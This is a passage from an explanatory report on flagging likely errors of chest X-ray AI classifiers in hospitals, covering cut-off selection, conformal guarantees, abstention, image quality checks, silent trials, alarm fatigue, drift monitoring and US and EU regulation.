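| 32% | 75 | 48 | 1 in 503 |
| 50% | 117 | 54 | 1 in 769 |

### A cut-off from reading capacity

If the radiologists can reread 25 extra films a day, they can reread 1,000 in 40 days. The hospital sorts the negative calls of the past 40 days by flag score and sets the cut-off at the 1,000th highest. This gives roughly the result in the third row, with about half of the misses caught. The method needs only scores, not confirmed misses, so a hospital can use it from the first week.

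The cut-off fixes the average workload, but the number of flagged films would still vary by chance, by about five a day in either direction. A hospital that can't handle this variation could rank each day's films and reread the top 25. This keeps the workload constant, but whether a film is reread then depends on which other films arrived that day, and the hospital can't know the ranking until the day is over.

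The table also shows that reading 47 films a day instead of 24 would catch ten more misses. These come from about 930 more films, a rate of one miss in 91 films, compared with one in 32 for the first 952.

### A cut-off from a tolerated error rate

Suppose the hospital instead tolerates one missed pneumothorax in 500 unmarked negative calls. It then needs the cut-off in the fifth row, which marks 75 films a day, three times the capacity. The hospital would not have seen this conflict if it had chosen the cut-off by capacity alone. To resolve it, the hospital has to find more readers, tolerate more misses or get a better flag.

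Setting the threshold by a target error rate also requires experts to reread unmarked films, which the capacity method doesn't. If they reread all 6,279 and found 12 misses, the observed miss rate would be one in 523, but its upper 95% confidence limit would be about one in 323. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 500, they could find at most six misses in those films. Finding no misses in a random sample of 1,500 unmarked films would also be enough.

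The error rate also depends on how common the disease is. If pneumothorax became twice as common, the same cut-off would leave about twice as many misses among the unmarked films, even though neither the classifier nor the flag had got worse.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use confirmed past cases to set a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution.

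To catch at least a share 1 − α of missed pneumothoraces, the hospital collects the flag scores of n confirmed misses, sorts them from low to high and puts the cut-off at number

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 60 misses and α = 10%, k is 6, so the flag marks every film that scores at least as high as the sixth-lowest miss. The proof takes two sentences. A new miss joins the 60 old ones, and if nothing distinguishes it from them, it is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the order. Its chance of taking one of the six lowest places, and so escaping the flag, is 6/61 = 9.8%.

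A 95% guarantee requires n to be at least 19. If n is smaller, k is 0 and the guarantee holds only if the flag marks everything. A typical classifier would miss about 18 pneumothoraces in the public expert-labelled collections, just short of the 19 needed.

The guarantee holds only on average over the possible sets of 60 misses. For any one set, the true share caught would typically be about four percentage points higher or lower. The guarantee covers all misses together, so the flag could catch nearly every missed pneumothorax with a chest drain and far fewer of those without. It also doesn't require a good score. With a random score, the flag would meet the guarantee by marking about 90% of all negative calls. The flag in the table meets it by marking 117 films a day.

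The calculation assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing the probabilities, and this assumption fails at a new hospital. If the missed cases there score one standard deviation lower on the flag than those used to set the cut-off, the share caught falls from 90% to 61%, and the calculation does not reveal the drop. A change only in how common pneumothorax is matters less, because the guarantee applies to the misses regardless of their number. Repeating the calculation with confirmed misses from the new hospital corrects the problem.

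### Abstaining on single findings

Some software withholds a doubtful answer instead of marking it. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a paper in *Scientific Reports* on a DenseNet-121 that abstains separately for each finding. When the classifier answered only 70% of the questions about NIH films, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.07 to 0.09 higher for each of the four findings than when it answered all of them, a 25% to 36% reduction in balanced error.

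*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, a preprint by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), is very probably the earlier version of this work, since it uses the same method, network and datasets. The score is the entropy of the output probability, so it is a confidence baseline and not an internal signal. To set the cut-off for each finding, Aperstein and colleagues tried the 75th to 95th percentiles of entropy among correctly classified films and kept the one that gave the best AUC without withholding more than a set share of predictions, 25% by default.

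The share withheld on new films was often far from that limit:

| Films and finding | Withheld | AUC, all films | AUC, films kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest (Spain), effusion | 36.0% | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| PadChest, consolidation | 25.1% | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| NIH, effusion | 45.7% | 0.809 | 0.786 |
| NIH, consolidation | 43.0% | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | 3.0% | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| MIMIC-CXR, consolidation | 1.7% | 0.829 | 0.830 |

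The entropy cut-off for effusion was 0.64 on NIH films, which withholds predictions with probabilities between about 0.34 and 0.66. On MIMIC-CXR it was 0.69, which withholds only those between about 0.46 and 0.54. A radiology department that had planned to receive a quarter of the effusion predictions could have received nearly half of them or almost none.

Abstaining on entropy lowered the AUC on NIH films for three of the four findings but raised the F1 score for all four. The F1 score can rise because predictions close to 0.5 are often wrong, as a radiologist would expect from the classifier's score, and removing them makes the rest more accurate. The AUC can still fall because the remaining errors are confident ones, which a radiologist would not expect from that score and which can worsen the ranking of the remaining films.

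Aperstein and colleagues conclude that entropy gave the best average AUC, 0.83 compared with 0.79 without abstention. However, the four values in their comparison average only 0.80. For consolidation, both methods they tested lowered the AUC, from 0.87 to 0.81 and 0.77. They also describe a rule that accepts a whole film if the classifier is confident about at least one finding. This rule would accept a film if the classifier was confident that edema was absent but unsure about effusion, so abstaining on each finding separately, as Yesil describes, is safer.

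Reviewing the withheld answers takes more work than the coverage figure suggests. If the classifier independently withholds 30% of its answers for each of four findings, 76% of films have at least one withheld answer. In practice, the withheld answers probably cluster on the same films, which would lower this share.

Abstention can be much more efficient on other tasks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the software withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, and 12 of them were wrong. But it failed to withhold 22 of the 34 errors, and errors were about five times as common there as missed pneumothoraces are among the negative calls in the 10,000-film example.

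### Image quality before the classifier runs

Some films should not reach the classifier, and the hospital should repeat the exposure or correct the file instead of asking for a second opinion. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* lists poor framing and positioning, such as a shoulder blade covering part of the lung, as the main reasons for rejecting chest films. It also reports that radiographers and radiologists often judge quality differently, so a hospital has to decide whose standard the software should follow.

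*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free set of tools built from films taken at 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC standardises brightness, removes text, crops borders, and flags lateral views and poor-quality images for review. At a specificity of 96.7%, it caught 34.0% of the poor-quality images. Most of those it missed had scratches or missing pixels. With such images excluded from the test, it caught all the other poor-quality images, including blurred, badly framed and low-contrast ones.

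Selby and colleagues designed AutoQC to clean datasets before training. A hospital that runs it in front of a working classifier should use its checks to stop or redirect films, but not let it alter the pixels. In 0.47% of films, the text remover mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text and painted over part of the lung. That is tolerable in a training set but not in a film used to decide a patient's care. Removing text can also harm the performance of a classifier trained on films with text. A network that Selby and colleagues trained on the original films to recognise the projection did significantly worse once the text was removed.

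The tools took about 17 seconds per film on 100 processors and a graphics card, so 250 films a day would take 71 minutes. Reading the view from the file's header would be faster but less reliable. The series description field in the header named a projection in only 56.5% of the files, and using it would have misidentified a lateral film as frontal in 2.9% of those.

### From a silent trial to live use

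A hospital should first run the classifier and the flag in a silent trial, in which radiologists don't see the output. During the trial, the hospital learns how many films the flag marks per day and whether the software can handle the local files. It also collects reports that the classifier hasn't influenced. Once radiologists see the output, they may repeat the classifier's mistakes in their reports, which makes the reports much less useful for finding what the classifier missed.

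The trial takes longer when misses are rarer. The hypothetical hospital collects 60 missed pneumothoraces in 40 days, if experts find them all. If the prevalence were 0.38% instead of 3%, collecting 60 with the same classifier would take more than ten months.

The hospital then resets the classifier's thresholds on local films, since thresholds from another hospital can fail badly, as they did for edema at Stanford. It must do this before setting the flag's cut-off, because a cut-off chosen earlier would be based partly on errors that the new thresholds remove. Suppose that the 952 negative calls with the smallest margins contain 30 of the 60 misses. Lowering the classifier's threshold enough to make these calls positive halves the misses without any flag. A flag that catches half of the remaining 30 and marks 10% of the correct calls then finds one miss in every 56 marked films, compared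 with one in 32 before the threshold was lowered.

Each finding needs its own cut-off, but the same readers must reread the flagged films for every finding. If a flag marks 5% of films for each of fourteen findings, independently, it marks 51% of films at least once. The hospital should therefore set one daily total for rereads and divide it among the findings according to harm. Rereading the last film flagged for pneumothorax within that total should prevent about as much harm as rereading the last one flagged for effusion.

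Hospitals shouldn't copy each other's settings either. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one product, hChestXR, at three Turkish hospitals and a Bulgarian one, using the same threshold at all four. They compared its calls with CT scans of 940 patients, counting only findings that were also visible on the radiograph. Sensitivity for effusion ranged from 69% to 91%. The share of positive effusion calls that were correct ranged from 14% to 89%, partly because effusion was present on 4.3% of films at one hospital and on 26% to 33% at the others. A flag for false positives would need to catch a much larger share of the positive effusion calls at the hospital where effusion was rare than at the others.

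### What the reader sees

For a flagged decision, the hospital can hide the classifier's result, show it with a warning or send the film to a second reader.

Hiding a flagged result protects the reader from a wrong suggestion, but the display must say that there is no result for this finding, because a reader may take a blank for a negative call. Showing the result with a warning keeps the information on the screen, but readers may ignore the warning. Adding a second reader takes the most time, and gives an independent opinion only if that reader can't see the classifier's call. It makes sense to reserve second reads for findings such as pneumothorax, where a miss is dangerous.

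In triage, the simplest use of a flag is to move a doubtful negative film up the list. Some products have a separate category for doubtful films. *Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality* describes qXR, which sorted films from 35 Indian centres into normal, abnormal and "to be reviewed", so that the normal category contained only films classified as normal with high confidence.

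The best evidence on choosing between these displays comes from the deferral experiment of September 2026. Its accuracy of 97.5% depended on three options: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI guidance. With only the first two options, the best accuracy was 92.0%, no better than the AI by itself. Nearly all of the gain came from deciding when a radiologist should see the AI's output. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-option version overfitted the small dataset, but if so, it is odd that the three-option version did so well on the same films.

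Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets, reaching 98.8% on CheXpert and 96.9% on VinDr-CXR, compared with 91.0% and 94.0% for the best single option. These results are weaker evidence because the team simulated the AI and the guided radiologists by randomly flipping correct labels, at a rate that depended on the finding. Real readers and classifiers tend to fail on the same faint cases, so switching between them helps less in practice.

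Deferral also doesn't help if the person who receives the film makes the same mistake. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which deferral moved errors elsewhere instead of removing them.

### Alarm fatigue and unflagged films

People who get many false alarms start to ignore them or check them carelessly, which is known as alarm fatigue. The flag in the example marks 24 films a day, with about 31 false alarms for every real miss, so on many days none of the marked films is a real miss.

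These alarms add to the classifier's own. In the hChestXR test, the product made 487 false-positive calls across seven findings on 940 films, or 52 per 100 films. This rate may differ in routine work, where few patients get a CT. Basar and colleagues warn that false positives can reduce trust and add to alert fatigue, especially if the software interrupts the reader. A mark in the reading list is therefore better than a pop-up, and the hospital should raise the cut-off if readers start to dismiss marks within seconds.

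Radiologists may also trust unflagged results too much, which can cancel the benefit of the flag. Suppose they read every film and, without the flag, find 48 (80%) of the 60 pneumothoraces the classifier misses. With the flag, they look harder at marked films and find 27 of the 30 misses there. To find 48 in total, they must also find 21 (70%) of the 30 on unmarked films. If they relax and find fewer, the flag has made care worse, even though its measured performance hasn't changed.

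For this reason, the display shouldn't put a green tick or the word "reliable" on unflagged results. A developer can measure the effect in a reading test that compares how many pneumothoraces radiologists find on the same unflagged films with the flag on and with it off.

### Logs, audits and drift

To investigate errors later, the hospital should log for each film the software versions, the classifier's probabilities and thresholds, the flag's score and cut-off, what the reader saw and when, and the final report. Without the versions, an audit could mix decisions from before and after an update. For the audit, perhaps every three months, the hospital sends experts a sample of flagged and unflagged films and weights the results to get a fair estimate.

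Drift monitoring is a separate task from flagging individual films. It checks the whole stream of films for changes over time, such as those caused by a new scanner, and can detect them even when no single film looks unusual. Suppose the flagged share of negative calls rises from 10.3% to 13%. That is 30 films a day instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance on any single day. Over 20 days, it is about 603 films instead of 476, which is six standard deviations more than expected.

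An increase like this shows that something has changed, but the classifier may not have become worse. A new ward that sends many portable films might raise the number of marks without raising the number of errors. Errors can also rise without more marks, if the classifier starts missing a finding with full confidence. The hospital should therefore also count the positive calls for each finding every week. A classifier that starts missing nearly all edema will probably make far fewer positive calls for it, and the count would show the drop.

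A hospital that rereads the 25 highest-scoring films each day can't use the number of flagged films as a signal, because that number is always 25. It should track the 25th-highest score instead.

### Products that return only yes or no

Many hospitals can't compute any of the scores above because their vendor doesn't give them the activations or the probabilities. For example, hChestXR returned only a yes or no for each finding and a box around the suspected area, so Basar and colleagues couldn't calculate an AUROC or test other thresholds. A hospital using it couldn't compute a margin either.

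The hospital can still run a second, independent classifier on the same films and treat disagreement as a flag. If the second model also had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for pneumothorax, and its errors were independent of the vendor's, it would make a positive call on 48 of the 60 missed cases and on 461 of the correct negatives. One in 11 of these disagreements would be a miss, compared with one in 32 for the activation flag. But two networks trained on similar films often share weaknesses. If the second model caught only 15 of the 60, the yield would drop to one in 32. If both models rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, both will miss it in untreated patients, and there will be no disagreement to flag the error.

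*A Dirichlet Distribution-Based Trust-Adaptive Ensemble Approach for Pneumonia Classification* (Harib, Fouad and Mahmoud, 2026) combines the yes-or-no answers of eight models for children's chest radiographs. The method weights each model's vote by a trust score that it keeps updating, and it can return "Indeterminate" instead of an answer. It uses only the models' final answers, so one of the eight could be a vendor's product.

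A hospital can count positive calls and audit samples with any product. At the next purchase, it can ask the vendor for the probabilities, the thresholds and advance notice of every update.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

Hospitals need notice of updates because American rules let manufacturers change a model without a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan together with the product. The manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as planned, but an update that meets the plan can still shift the scores a hospital used to set its cut-offs. According to an FDA table, the final guidance on these plans for AI devices dates from 4 December 2024. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the agency issued final guidance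 on them again in August 2025.

The FDA's main document on monitoring AI devices after sale is still a draft, as far as the public record shows. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* dates from January 2025 and is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, it advises manufacturers on how and when to describe their monitoring plans in an application. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, which is for guidance the agency says it intends to publish "as resources permit". A guide by Chen (2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

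FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final. The binding duties are older and more general. For example, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a discussion paper that the FDA issued on 18 August 2026, but that paper concerns generative AI, not classifiers of this kind.

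In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires every manufacturer to collect and analyse data on how its device performs after sale, and to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The regulation doesn't mention flags or drift, so a manufacturer has some freedom in how it monitors a classifier. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring and logging duties for high-risk systems, but these did not yet apply in October 2026.
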